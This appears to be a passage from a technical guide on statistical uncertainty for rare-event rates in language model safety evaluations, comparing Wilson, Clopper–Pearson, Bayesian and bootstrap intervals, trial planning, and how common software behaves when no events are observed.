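| 0/100 | 3.70% | 3.62% | 2.47% | 3.59% | 2.95% |
| 0/300 | 1.26% | 1.22% | 0.83% | 1.22% | 0.99% |
| 0/1,000 | 0.383% | 0.368% | 0.251% | 0.368% | 0.299% |
| Large n | 3.84/n | 3.69/n | 2.51/n | 3.69/n | 3.00/n |

When no events are observed, the Wilson upper limit is higher than the Clopper–Pearson limit from 46 trials onwards. This is an exception to the usual description of Clopper–Pearson as the wider method. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, call it overly conservative and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for language model evaluations. An evaluator with 100 clean trials who chooses Wilson to get a narrower interval will get one that is slightly wider than Clopper–Pearson.

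For most other results, the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson interval, as it is usually described. For 50 events in 100 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 39.8% to 60.2% and the Wilson interval from 40.4% to 59.6%. For 1 event in 100 trials, both intervals end at about 5.4%, and Clopper–Pearson is wider only because it starts at 0.03% instead of 0.18%. With no events, both intervals start at zero, so this difference disappears.

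### One-sided Wilson bounds

To turn a Wilson interval into a one-sided 95% bound, the evaluator replaces 1.96 with 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. After no events, the upper bound is then

2.71/(n + 2.71)

or about 2.7/n in a large sample. The exact bound is about 3.0/n, so the Wilson bound is roughly 10% too low. If the true rate is just above it, the chance of seeing no events is 7.9% with 20 trials, 6.9% with 100, and about 6.7% in very large samples. The evaluator has promised at most 5%.

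In large samples, the two-sided Wilson limit errs in the opposite direction from the one-sided bound. If the true rate equals the two-sided limit, the chance of observing no occurrences is 2.1% instead of 2.5%. The normal approximation is inaccurate in both cases, but the direction of the error depends on the confidence level, so a check on two-sided intervals is weak evidence of how accurate the one-sided bound is.

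The low bound makes a safety claim too easy to obtain. With the one-sided Wilson bound, 268 trials without an event are enough to claim a rate below 1%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time. The exact bound requires 299 trials for the same claim.

*Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, by Looney and McCracken, compares eight one-sided bounds using a dentist's test of whether dental devices interfered with a neurostimulator. The test had no failures in 70 trials. The table shows the upper bounds from six of the methods and the chance of seeing no failures if the true rate equalled each bound. That chance should be 5%, and a higher figure means the bound is too low.

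| Method | 95% upper bound for 0/70 | Chance of no failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-P | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| Wilson | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Uniform prior | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Agresti–Coull (two successes and two failures added) | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The mid-P method is a version of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result. When no events are observed, its one-sided 95% upper bound U satisfies ½(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so (1 − U)^n, the chance shown in the table, is 10%. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% mid-P interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which makes it equal to the exact one-sided 95% bound.

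Looney and McCracken prefer the Clopper–Pearson interval when there are no events, partly because its length is moderate and it has simple formulas for the bound and the sample size.

Other statisticians have designed one-sided bounds that correct for the skewness of the binomial distribution. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott examined one by Cai and one of their own, along with eight older methods. With 30 trials, both skewness-corrected bounds had coverage close to 95% for almost all true rates, but at worst coverage fell to 88% for Cai's bound and 90.1% for Liu and Kott's.

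For upper bounds, these low points occur just above the limit for a sample with no events. For 0 events in 30 trials, Cai's formula gives 6.5%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%, and for 0 events in a large sample it gives about 2.0/n. Cai's bound may suit an auditor who expects to find some errors in every sample, but it is a poor choice for claims about behaviour that was never observed.

Liu and Kott's results also suggest that the one-sided Wilson upper bound tends to cover small true rates too often. This seems to contradict the calculation above, but coverage varies with the true rate. In a large sample, the chance that the bound falls below the true rate is 6.7% when the true rate is just above the bound for no events, but only 1.1% just before the true rate reaches the bound for one event. The average over this range is below 5%. That average can understate the risk of relying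 on a claim that a rate is below 1%, because the claim is most likely to be wrong when the true rate is just above 1%.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

The choice between these methods depends partly on what "95%" should mean. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) gives the traditional definition, which requires coverage of at least 95% at every possible true rate. Clopper–Pearson satisfies this definition for independent trials. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals satisfy a looser one, which requires coverage close to 95% but allows it to fall below 95% at some rates.

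Statisticians argued about this in the comments published with Brown and colleagues' paper. George Casella objected to intervals that miss their stated confidence level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. They also said that Brown and colleagues had called Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" without measuring the waste. Corcoran and Mehta examined two less conservative methods that also guarantee 95% coverage. With 25 trials, these methods gave intervals at most 2.5 percentage points longer than the Jeffreys interval.

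Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals could be 8% to 10% longer on average than the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals, a difference they did not consider negligible. They also argued that readers already understand "95%" as an approximation, because most statistical models are only approximately true and many modern methods have only approximate coverage. In their view, insisting on a strict guarantee for one model makes its intervals needlessly imprecise.

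One argument for exact methods is that the binomial model is sometimes an unusually accurate description of the data. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) makes a similar argument and notes that some regulatory authorities require exact methods. It also stresses that guaranteeing a minimum coverage makes the intervals longer on average, so a larger sample is needed to reach a given expected length.

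For results of exactly zero, the case for guaranteed coverage is stronger than this debate suggests. The exact one-sided bound is the lowest that any method with guaranteed coverage can give, so less conservative two-sided methods, such as those that Corcoran and Mehta examined, can't improve on it. It is also only slightly higher than the one-sided Wilson bound, which lacks the guarantee. For 0 events in 1,000 trials, the exact bound is 0.30% and the Wilson bound is 0.27%.

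Guaranteed coverage is better when someone will act on a single claim and a false assurance would have serious consequences. Examples include a decision to release a model, a limit in a contract or regulation, and a published statement that a harmful act occurs in less than 1% of cases. It also gives the evaluator no reason to look for a method that gives a lower number.

Average coverage is a reasonable aim when an evaluator reports many rates and readers mainly want to see how precise they are, as in a chart of success rates on 40 tasks. Clopper–Pearson would make most of the chart's error bars longer than necessary, and no decision depends on any single limit being correct.

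The guarantee covers only random variation between independent trials. Liu and Kott point out that even the Clopper–Pearson interval can fail to meet it with data from complex samples, and repeated runs of the same prompts cause a similar problem. An exact upper bound calculated from 1,000 trials is far too low if those trials carry only as much information as 50 independent ones.

### Planning the number of trials

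The formula for the bound also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. To claim that a rate is below a threshold p₀, the evaluator needs enough trials that a model with a true rate of p₀ would show no events at most 5% of the time:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

| Claim | Trials needed without an event |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 2% | 149 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
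| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

AISI's sabotage suite had 297 scenarios. If each scenario were run once, independently, and the behaviour never occurred, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.004%, slightly too high to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

A plan that allows no events needs the fewest trials to support a claim, but a model whose true rate is well below the threshold can still fail. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.1%. The chance of seeing no events in 299 trials is 0.999^299, or 74%, so the model would fail about one test in four. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2,800 or lower.

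The evaluator can improve these chances by allowing one or two events and running more trials. Under each plan below, a model with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Events allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

Allowing one event adds 174 trials and reduces the better model's chance of failing the test from 26% to 8%. This seems worthwhile if trials are easy to run and a failed test would delay a release. It makes less sense for behaviour so serious that a single occurrence would change the decision, whatever the estimated rate.

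All of these plans often fail a model with a true rate of 0.5%, even though that rate meets the 1% threshold. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the rate is above 1%. Reliably distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes many more trials.

The evaluator must choose the plan before starting. Suppose they intend to run 299 trials and allow no events, but one event occurs, so they continue to 473 trials and apply the second plan, which allows one event. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing after 299 trials. It also has a 2.6% chance of having one event in those trials and none in the next 174. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, although either plan alone would have kept it below 5%.

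### Several categories without an event

Safety evaluations often divide prompts into categories of harm. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 categories with 50 independent trials each and sees no events in any of them. The evaluator can calculate three upper bounds, each of which supports a different claim.

| Claim | Calculation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate across the 20 categories | 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) | 0.30% |
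| The rate in the worst category | 1 − 0.05^(1/50) | 5.8% |
| A separate bound for each category, all correct together | 1 − 0.0025^(1/50) | 11.3% |

The pooled bound of 0.30% uses all 1,000 trials. It remains valid if the categories have different rates, because unequal rates make zero events less likely than equal rates with the same average. But it only loosely limits the rate in any one category. If the true rate were 5% in one category and zero in the other 19, the average would be 0.25%, which is within the pooled bound. The evaluation would have no events about 8% of the time, since only 50 of the 1,000 trials could produce the behaviour.

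If an evaluation runs 50 trials in each of 20 categories and never observes the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the rate in the worst category is 5.8%, the same as for a single category with 50 clean trials. If some category has a true rate above 5.8%, the chance that its own 50 trials are all clean is less than 5%. The whole evaluation can be clean only if those trials are, so the chance of wrongly claiming that no category exceeds 5.8% is also less than 5%. The evaluator does not need to correct for having tested 20 categories.

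The same reasoning works when the behaviour was observed in some categories. The evaluator calculates an ordinary 95% upper bound for each category and reports the largest as a bound on the worst rate. The reported bound can be too low only if the bound for the worst category is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Separate claims about each category do need a correction for multiple comparisons. If every category had a true rate just above 5.8%, each would have about a 5% chance of showing no events, and so of getting a bound that is too low. With 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by 20, which leaves a 0.25% chance of error for each category. This raises the bound for each category with no events to 11.3% and keeps the chance that any of the 20 bounds is wrong to at most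 5%.

The evaluator can put the worst category below 5.8% but can't give each category a separate bound of 5.8%, because the bound on the worst category would have been higher if any category had events. If one category had 5 events in 50 trials, the largest uncorrected bound would rise to 19.9%, and the evaluator could say only that every category's rate was below 19.9%. With the Bonferroni correction, the 19 categories without events would still have separate bounds of 11.3%. The correction gives higher bounds when no category has events, but it lets the evaluator make separate claims about the clean categories when other categories have events.

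The number of trials needed depends on which claim the evaluation is meant to support. Showing that the worst of 20 categories has a rate below 1% takes 299 trials without the behaviour in each category, or 5,980 in total. Separate Bonferroni bounds below 1% take 597 in each, or 11,940 in total. Showing that the average rate is below 1% takes only 299 trials altogether. Dividing them equally among the categories raises this to 300, or 15 per category, and the upper bound on the worst category's rate is then 18.1%.

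## What the bootstrap does when every outcome is the same

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the observed data and measuring how much the result varies between them. It also works for statistics that have no simple standard error formula. If every trial had the same outcome, however, every new sample is identical to the original, so the usual bootstrap intervals either have zero width or can't be calculated.

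### Resampling and the percentile interval

The simplest bootstrap interval is the percentile interval. To calculate one for a rate, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw n outcomes at random from the n observed outcomes, with replacement, so that some trials appear several times and others not at all. This new sample is a resample.
2. Calculate the rate in the resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, typically between 1,000 and 10,000.
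4. Sort the resampled rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

For 10 events in 20 trials, the percentile interval runs from 30% to 70%, almost the same as the Wilson interval of 29.9% to 70.1%.

For a single rate, the evaluator could skip the simulation. Each draw has probability p̂ of picking an event, so the number of events in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n trials and rate p̂. The standard deviation of the resampled rates is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is the standard error in the Wald interval. The bootstrap and the Wald interval both substitute the observed rate for the true one, and they fail when the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

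If an evaluator sees 0 events in 20 trials, every bootstrap draw is a zero, so every resampled rate and every percentile is 0%. Taking more resamples does not help, because it adds no information beyond the original 20 trials. It only reduces the random error of the simulation, which is already zero here.

Weighting the observations differently does not help either. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) describes several bootstraps that use random weights instead of whole-number counts. In one of them, the Bayesian bootstrap, every observation has a positive weight in every resample, but any weighted average of zeros is still zero.

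*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coverage test can miss this problem. If every sample drawn for the test gives the same statistic, each interval is a single point that appears to equal the true value, so measured coverage is 100%.

### How BCa adjusts the percentiles

The percentile interval always uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, uses the same resamples but adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness with two constants.

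The bias constant, z₀, depends on the share of resampled rates that are below the observed rate:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled rates below p̂)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If half of the resampled rates are below the observed rate, z₀ is zero.

The acceleration, a, measures skewness. The evaluator leaves out each trial in turn and calculates the rate in the other n − 1 trials. If uᵢ is the observed rate minus the rate without trial i, then

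a = Σuᵢ³ / ( 6 × (Σuᵢ²)^(3/2) )

For a sample that contains both outcomes, the acceleration simplifies to (1 − 2p̂) / (6√(np̂(1 − p̂))). It is zero at an observed rate of 50% and grows as events become rarer.

The evaluator then replaces 2.5% and 97.5% with

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper limit. If both constants are zero, the formula gives back 2.5% and 97.5%, and the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

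Owen explains that this formula assumes some increasing transformation of the estimate follows a normal distribution, with a bias that depends on z₀ and a standard error that changes with the true value at a rate set by *a*. This assumption suits a skewed statistic, but it requires the estimate to vary.

### Why BCa fails when all outcomes are the same

With no events in n trials, leaving out any one trial still gives a rate of 0%. Every uᵢ is zero, so the acceleration is 0/0, which is undefined. The simplified formula does not apply because its derivation divides by p̂(1 − p̂), which is also zero.

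The value of z₀ depends on how the evaluator counts ties, which are resampled rates equal to the observed rate. Here every resampled rate is a tie:

| Treatment of ties | Share counted as below the observed rate | z₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | minus infinity |
| Counted as half | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counted in full | 1 | plus infinity |

The same values apply when every trial is an event.

Choosing values for the two constants would still give an interval from 0% to 0%. The constants only determine which percentiles to use, and when every resampled rate is 0%, every percentile is 0%. Owen notes that BCa intervals always lie between the smallest and largest observations, and sets the interval to a single point when all observations are equal. This convention is convenient in a simulation study of averages, where identical values are a rare nuisance, but it is bad for a safety evaluation,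 where the main finding may be that a behaviour never occurs.

The bootstrap-t takes the difference between each resample's rate and the observed rate, and divides it by that resample's standard error. It then uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of ±1.96. When all outcomes are the same, every ratio is 0/0, and the final step multiplies by the original sample's standard error, which is also zero.

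### One event in 20 trials

A sample with a single event is the closest case in which these intervals exist. If 1 event occurs in 20 trials, 35.8% of resamples have no events and 37.7% have one, the same probabilities as for real samples of 20 when the true rate is 5%. At least 97.5% of resamples have three events or fewer, so the percentile interval runs from 0% to 15%.

The percentile interval starts at 0% whenever more than 2.5% of resamples contain no events. With 20 trials, this happens even when three events were observed. That lower limit is too low, because a behaviour with a true rate of exactly 0% could not have occurred even once.

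The BCa interval for the same sample depends on how the evaluator counts ties:

| | Ties not counted | Ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resampled rates below 5% | 35.8% | 54.7% |
| z₀ | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Percentile for the lower limit | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Percentile for the upper limit | 96.0% | 99.92% |
| BCa interval | 0% to 15% | 0% to 25% |

The Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6%, so counting ties as half brings the upper BCa limit close to Wilson's, although the lower BCa limit is still zero. This upper BCa limit is also sensitive to chance in the simulation because, with 9,999 resamples, it depends on the seven or eight highest resampled rates.

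Leaving out ties also makes the interval depend on whether the evaluator counts events or non-events. If 19 of 20 trials are events, z₀ is −0.63 and a is −0.154. The percentile for the lower limit is less than one in a million, so the limit is the lowest resampled rate, usually 70% with 9,999 resamples. The interval for the event rate is then 70% to 100%, which implies a non-event rate between 0% and 30%. Counting the single non-event directly gives 0% to 15%.

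Counting ties as half removes this inconsistency, because the two intervals become 75% to 100% and 0% to 25%. Owen also counts ties as half, but for a different reason. With only two observations, leaving out ties gives an interval that excludes the larger observation, whereas counting them as half gives an interval from one observation to the other.

### What the software returns

The `bootstrap` function in SciPy uses BCa by default. The documentation for SciPy's *bootstrap* warns that the limits may be NaN ("not a number", a code for a missing value) if all the resampled values are identical. The function also issues a `DegenerateDataWarning`. The percentile method has no such warning:

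```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import bootstrap

outcomes = np.zeros(20)

bootstrap((outcomes,), np.mean).confidence_interval
# low = nan, high = nan, with a warning

bootstrap((outcomes,), np.mean, method="percentile").confidence_interval
# low = 0.0, high = 0.0, without a warning
```

NaN is the better of these two results because the evaluator can see that the method has failed, whereas an interval from 0 to 0 looks like a very precise measurement. SciPy's "basic" method subtracts the percentile limits from twice the observed rate, so it also gives 0 to 0. With 1 event in 20 trials, it gives −5% to 10%.

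SciPy describes the percentile method as rarely used in practice, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* lists it with the Wald interval as one of the two most common choices. If the second description is right for language model evaluations, many evaluators will get the zero-width interval without a warning.

The BCa interval can also depend on the SciPy version. An older copy of *_bootstrap.py* leaves out ties when it calculates z₀, but newer code counts each tie as half. For 1 event in 20 trials, the upper BCa limit would therefore be 15% with the older code and 25% with the newer. An evaluator who reports a BCa interval for a small sample should state the software version.

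Many evaluators working in R use `boot.ci`, a function in the boot package. Canty (2005), in *boot package*, quotes the part of its code that checks whether all the resampled values are identical. If they are, the function prints "All values of t are equal to", followed by the value, and returns `NULL`, R's empty object. The check was still there when varin sacha (2023), an R user, posted this output in *Cannot calculate confidence intervals NULL*, from code that had run without an error message.

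The check may treat 0% and 100% differently. It tests whether the values are equal to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ or a millionth of their average, whichever is smaller. If every trial is an event, the average is 1 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁸, so the check should detect that the values are identical. If no trial is an event, the average is 0 and so is the tolerance. No difference can be smaller than zero, so the check would miss that the values are identical, and the function would go on to calculate an interval. Evaluators who use `boot.ci` should test their own version on a column of zeros.

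If the function continues, its percentile interval has zero width. R Documentation's *boot.ci* explains that the function calculates the normal interval from the bootstrap variance unless the user supplies another one. The bootstrap variance is zero here, so by default the normal interval also has zero width. The same page describes a warning when a limit is the smallest or largest resampled value, which would at least alert an evaluator to the unstable limit for 19 events in 20 trials.

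An automated reporting script can hide these failures in several ways:

- A script that replaces missing values with zero will print "0% to 0%" for a behaviour that never occurred. If the behaviour occurred in every trial, it will print the impossible result "100% (0% to 0%)".
- A chart may leave out an error bar with missing limits, and a reader can't tell this from an error bar of zero width.
- In Python, NaN is neither greater nor smaller than any number. A script that blocks a release if `high > 0.01` will let the release through when `high` is missing.
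- Python normally shows a repeated warning only once for each line of code, so a loop over 40 tasks may produce a single warning.

A script could use the Wilson interval only when the bootstrap fails, but then seeing the behaviour once could lower the upper limit on its rate. For 0 events in 20 trials, the script would report a Wilson upper limit of 16.1%, and for 1 event it would report a bootstrap percentile limit of 15%. It is safer to use the same method for every rate in the table, calculated from the numbers of events and trials.

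### The pseudo-count bootstrap

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes a change to the data that stops the percentile interval from collapsing. The idea comes from the Agresti–Coull interval, which also adds artificial trials. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add one artificial event and one artificial non-event to the n observed outcomes.
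2. Draw n + 2 outcomes with replacement from this larger sample.
3. Calculate the rate, and repeat the draw many times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled rates.

The evaluator can add more than one pair, but the paper prefers one because two pairs often overcorrect.

The method is mainly useful for statistics that aren't simple proportions, such as the F1 score, because the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas do not apply to them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). To compute an interval for F1, the evaluator adds one artificial case to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label, and draws n + 4 cases in each resample.

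For a simple rate, adding the pair turns 0 events in 20 trials into 1 event in 22, so the pseudo-count interval is the ordinary percentile interval for that result. Resamples have no events 35.9% of the time, at most two 92.4% and at most three 98.4%. The 97.5th percentile is three events, so the interval runs from 0% to 3/22, or 13.6%.

The upper limit after no events is 3/(n + 2) in larger samples too. As n grows, the number of artificial events in a resample approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. In that distribution, the probability of at most two events is 92.0% and of at most three is 98.1%, so the 97.5th percentile stays at three.

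### Where the 3/n limit comes from

For large n, the pseudo-count limit is about 3/n, which matches the rule of three only by coincidence. The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, which depends on the chance of error that the evaluator accepts. In the pseudo-count limit, 3 is the number of copies of the artificial event in a resample, which can contain no other events because the evaluator observed none.

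Adding more pairs changes the interval even though the data stay the same:

| Added pairs | 95% interval for 0/20 | Large n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 13.6% | 0 to 3/n |
| 2 | 0% to 20.8% | 0 to 5/n |
| 4 | 3.6% to 28.6% | 1/n to 8/n |

With four added pairs, fewer than 2.5% of resamples have no events, so the interval excludes 0% even though the evaluator has no evidence that the behaviour ever occurs.

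Changing the confidence level also shows the difference from an exact method. These are the upper limits of two-sided intervals for 0 events in 20 trials:

| Confidence level | Pseudo-count bootstrap, one pair | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| 95% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| 99% | 18.2% | 23.3% |

The pseudo-count limit can only be a multiple of 1/22, so it is the same at the 90% and 95% levels. If the true rate were 13.6%, 5.3% of evaluations would show no events. That is close to the 5% expected for a one-sided 95% bound, but about twice the 2.5% expected for the upper limit of an equal-tailed 95% interval. A report that uses this interval should therefore not call its upper limit a 97.5% bound.

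In the pseudo-count bootstrap, the artificial pair works like a Bayesian prior. Combining the pair with the Bayesian bootstrap gives the artificial event a random share of the total weight, which follows a Beta(1, 21) distribution with a 95% interval of 0.12% to 16.1%. A uniform prior gives the same distribution after 0 events in 20 trials. The ordinary pseudo-count bootstrap gives an upper limit of 13.6% instead of 16.1% because it resamples whole outcomes.

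### Simulating from a smoothed rate

A parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a model instead of redrawing the observed outcomes. To apply it to a success rate, the evaluator chooses a starting rate and simulates many evaluations of n trials at that rate. Starting from the observed rate is the same as using the ordinary bootstrap, so an observed rate of 0% produces only zeros. The evaluator can avoid getting only zeros by starting from a smoothed rate, which is the observed rate recalculated after adding some artificial trials.

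For 0 events in 20 trials, three possible starting rates give these upper limits:

| Artificial trials added | Starting rate | 95% upper limit | Large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an event and half a non-event | 2.4% | 10% | 2/n |
| One event and one non-event | 4.5% | 15% | 3/n |
| Two events and two non-events | 8.3% | 20% | 5/n |

With one added pair, the parametric and pseudo-count bootstraps both have a 97.5th percentile of three events. Their limits differ because the parametric bootstrap divides by the 20 real trials and the pseudo-count bootstrap divides by 22. An advantage of the parametric bootstrap is that the evaluator must state the starting rate, so readers can see the assumption behind the limit. The pseudo-count bootstrap is easier to use for a statistic like F1, where a full model would need probabilities for all four combinations of labels.

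Both methods simulate what an evaluator might observe if the true rate were a particular smoothed value. An upper limit, however, depends on which true rates could plausibly have produced a sample with no events. The evaluator could find these by simulating many candidate rates, but this would only reproduce the Clopper–Pearson limit. For a single rate from independent trials, the evaluator can therefore use the exact formula without adding artificial trials or running a simulation.

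## How the intervals perform in simulations at evaluation sample sizes

Researchers can estimate the coverage of an interval method by simulating many samples at a known true rate. Three recent studies did this at the sample sizes common in language model evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) simulated the accuracy of text classifiers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analysing evaluation results.

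All three papers found that Wald and ordinary bootstrap intervals miss the true rate too often in small samples and that Wilson intervals do much better. But none gives separate results for true rates below 1%, which many safety claims are about.

### The three designs

| Study | True rates | Trials per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Drawn at random, uniformly from 0% to 100% | 3, 10, 30 and 100 |
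| Anglin | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% | 10 to 250 |
| Arawjo | 12 rates from 2% to 98% | 10 to 100 |

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates and simulated 200 samples per rate at each size, 80,000 samples in all. Arawjo simulated 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and size, and also drew small subsets from the results of larger benchmarks, treating the score on the whole benchmark as the true rate.

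In all of the simulations described here, the trials are independent.

### Wald and percentile intervals

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 trials, and less often with fewer. The percentile bootstrap's coverage was also too low. At the same actual coverage, both methods gave wider intervals than Wilson or Bayesian methods.

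Zero-width intervals explain only part of this shortfall. When true rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every event count from 0 to n is equally likely, so the probability that all n outcomes are identical, which produces a zero-width interval, is 2/(n + 1). This probability is 18% with 10 trials but only 2% with 100. At 100 trials, zero-width intervals account for about a quarter of the Wald interval's misses.

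Coverage falls much further short when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. At a true success rate of 95%, Anglin estimated coverage of 66% for both the Wald and percentile intervals with 20 trials. With 10 trials, the estimates were 40.1% for the Wald interval and 38.1% for the percentile interval. Even at true rates of 50% to 70%, Wald coverage was often around 92.5% in samples of fewer than 50.

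Anglin also found that when the percentile interval missed the true success rate, its lower limit was usually too high, which makes the classifier look better than it is. For a harmful behaviour, the equivalent error is an upper limit that is too low.

Bowyer and colleagues show the same faults in published results from a 20-question benchmark by LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents. Each agent had to spell strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

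On a 20-question benchmark, Wald intervals will often have zero width or include impossible values. A Wald interval extends below 0% when the observed rate is above zero but below z²/(n + z²), and above 100% when the observed rate falls short of 100% by less than that amount. This threshold, which is also the upper Wilson limit for an observed rate of 0%, is 16.1% with 20 questions. Scores of 0 and 20 therefore give zero-width intervals, and scores of 1 to 3 and 17 to 19 give impossible limits, so 8 of the 21 possible scores are affected. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults again on a 15-question mathematics competition, where they affect 8 of the 16 possible scores.

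### BCa and other bootstrap intervals

BCa raised coverage in Anglin's simulations. Coverage was reliably 95% or higher with more than 50 trials and a true rate below 90%. It was still too low with fewer than 50 trials at a true rate of 90%, and with fewer than 75 trials at a true rate of 95%.

Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because BCa has no usable interval when every trial in a sample has the same outcome. At a true success rate of 95%, all trials succeed in 7.7% of samples with 50 trials and 2.1% of samples with 75.

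Arawjo found almost no average benefit from BCa, probably because the tests included more extreme rates. The table gives the results for binary scores, averaged over all simulated rates and sample sizes except in the lowest-coverage column.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (points) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 0.441 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 0.436 |
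| BCa bootstrap | 82.4% | 16.6% | 20.1 | 0.464 |
| Bayesian | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 0.245 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 0.239 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 0.244 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 0.248 |

The lowest coverage is the worst result for any single combination of rate and sample size. Wald, percentile and BCa all have a minimum of 16.6%, which suggests that they failed on the same samples. With 10 trials and a true rate of 2%, 81.7% of samples have no events, so none of these methods can have coverage above 18.3%, which is close to the simulated figure. The bootstrap-t and a "smooth" bootstrap also fell to 16.6%.

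Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, but that threshold is too low for rare behaviours. When the true rate is 1%, the percentile bootstrap interval is 0% to 0% in 37% of samples of 100 items and in 4.9% of samples of 300.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval's lowest coverage in Anglin's simulations was 89%, with 11 trials and a true success rate of 95%. An exact calculation gives 89.8%. After two failures in 11 trials, the Wilson interval for the failure rate starts at 5.1%, just above the true rate of 5%, so the interval covers the true rate only when there are no failures or one. The Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper–Pearson's stayed at 95% or above, as guaranteed.

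Arawjo's interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true rate. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true rate and the nearest limit. Lower scores are better. The Wald interval is the narrowest in the table, but the penalties for its misses make its score almost twice that of the Wilson interval.

Clopper–Pearson scores only about 2% worse than Wilson. Its intervals are 10% wider on average, but they miss the true rate less often and by less. The small difference in score weakens the common objection that Clopper–Pearson is too conservative to use, especially since its coverage is guaranteed. Jeffreys has the best score, but Arawjo recommends Wilson, favoring frequentist methods in the package for consistency.

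The Bayesian interval did very well in the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This makes average coverage 95% by construction, whatever the number of trials.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran fairer tests, in which the true rates did not match the prior. The rates averaged about 17% in one test and about 83% in another. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of trials grew. Tests with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, using 3,000 samples for each, showed much the same pattern.

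The uniform-prior interval can have low coverage at true rates below those in these tests. With 10 trials and a true rate of 2%, the interval for one event starts above 2%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when there are no events, which gives a coverage of 81.7%, close to the minimum of 81.0% in Arawjo's table. The Wilson interval for one event starts at 1.8%, so its coverage in the same case is 98.4%.

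### What the simulations leave untested

Averaging coverage over uniformly distributed true rates obscures how the intervals perform near 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates this way, so only about one in 100 would be below 1%, and another one in 100 above 99%. A method that never covered these rates would lose only two percentage points of average coverage.

Anglin's highest success rate is 95%, or a failure rate of 5%. That is a sensible limit for a study of text classifiers, but an evaluator of dangerous behaviour usually wants to rule out much lower rates. Her procedure also excludes any bootstrap resample without a positive case. This has little effect when at least half of the trials succeed, but it would exclude every resample for a behaviour that never occurred.

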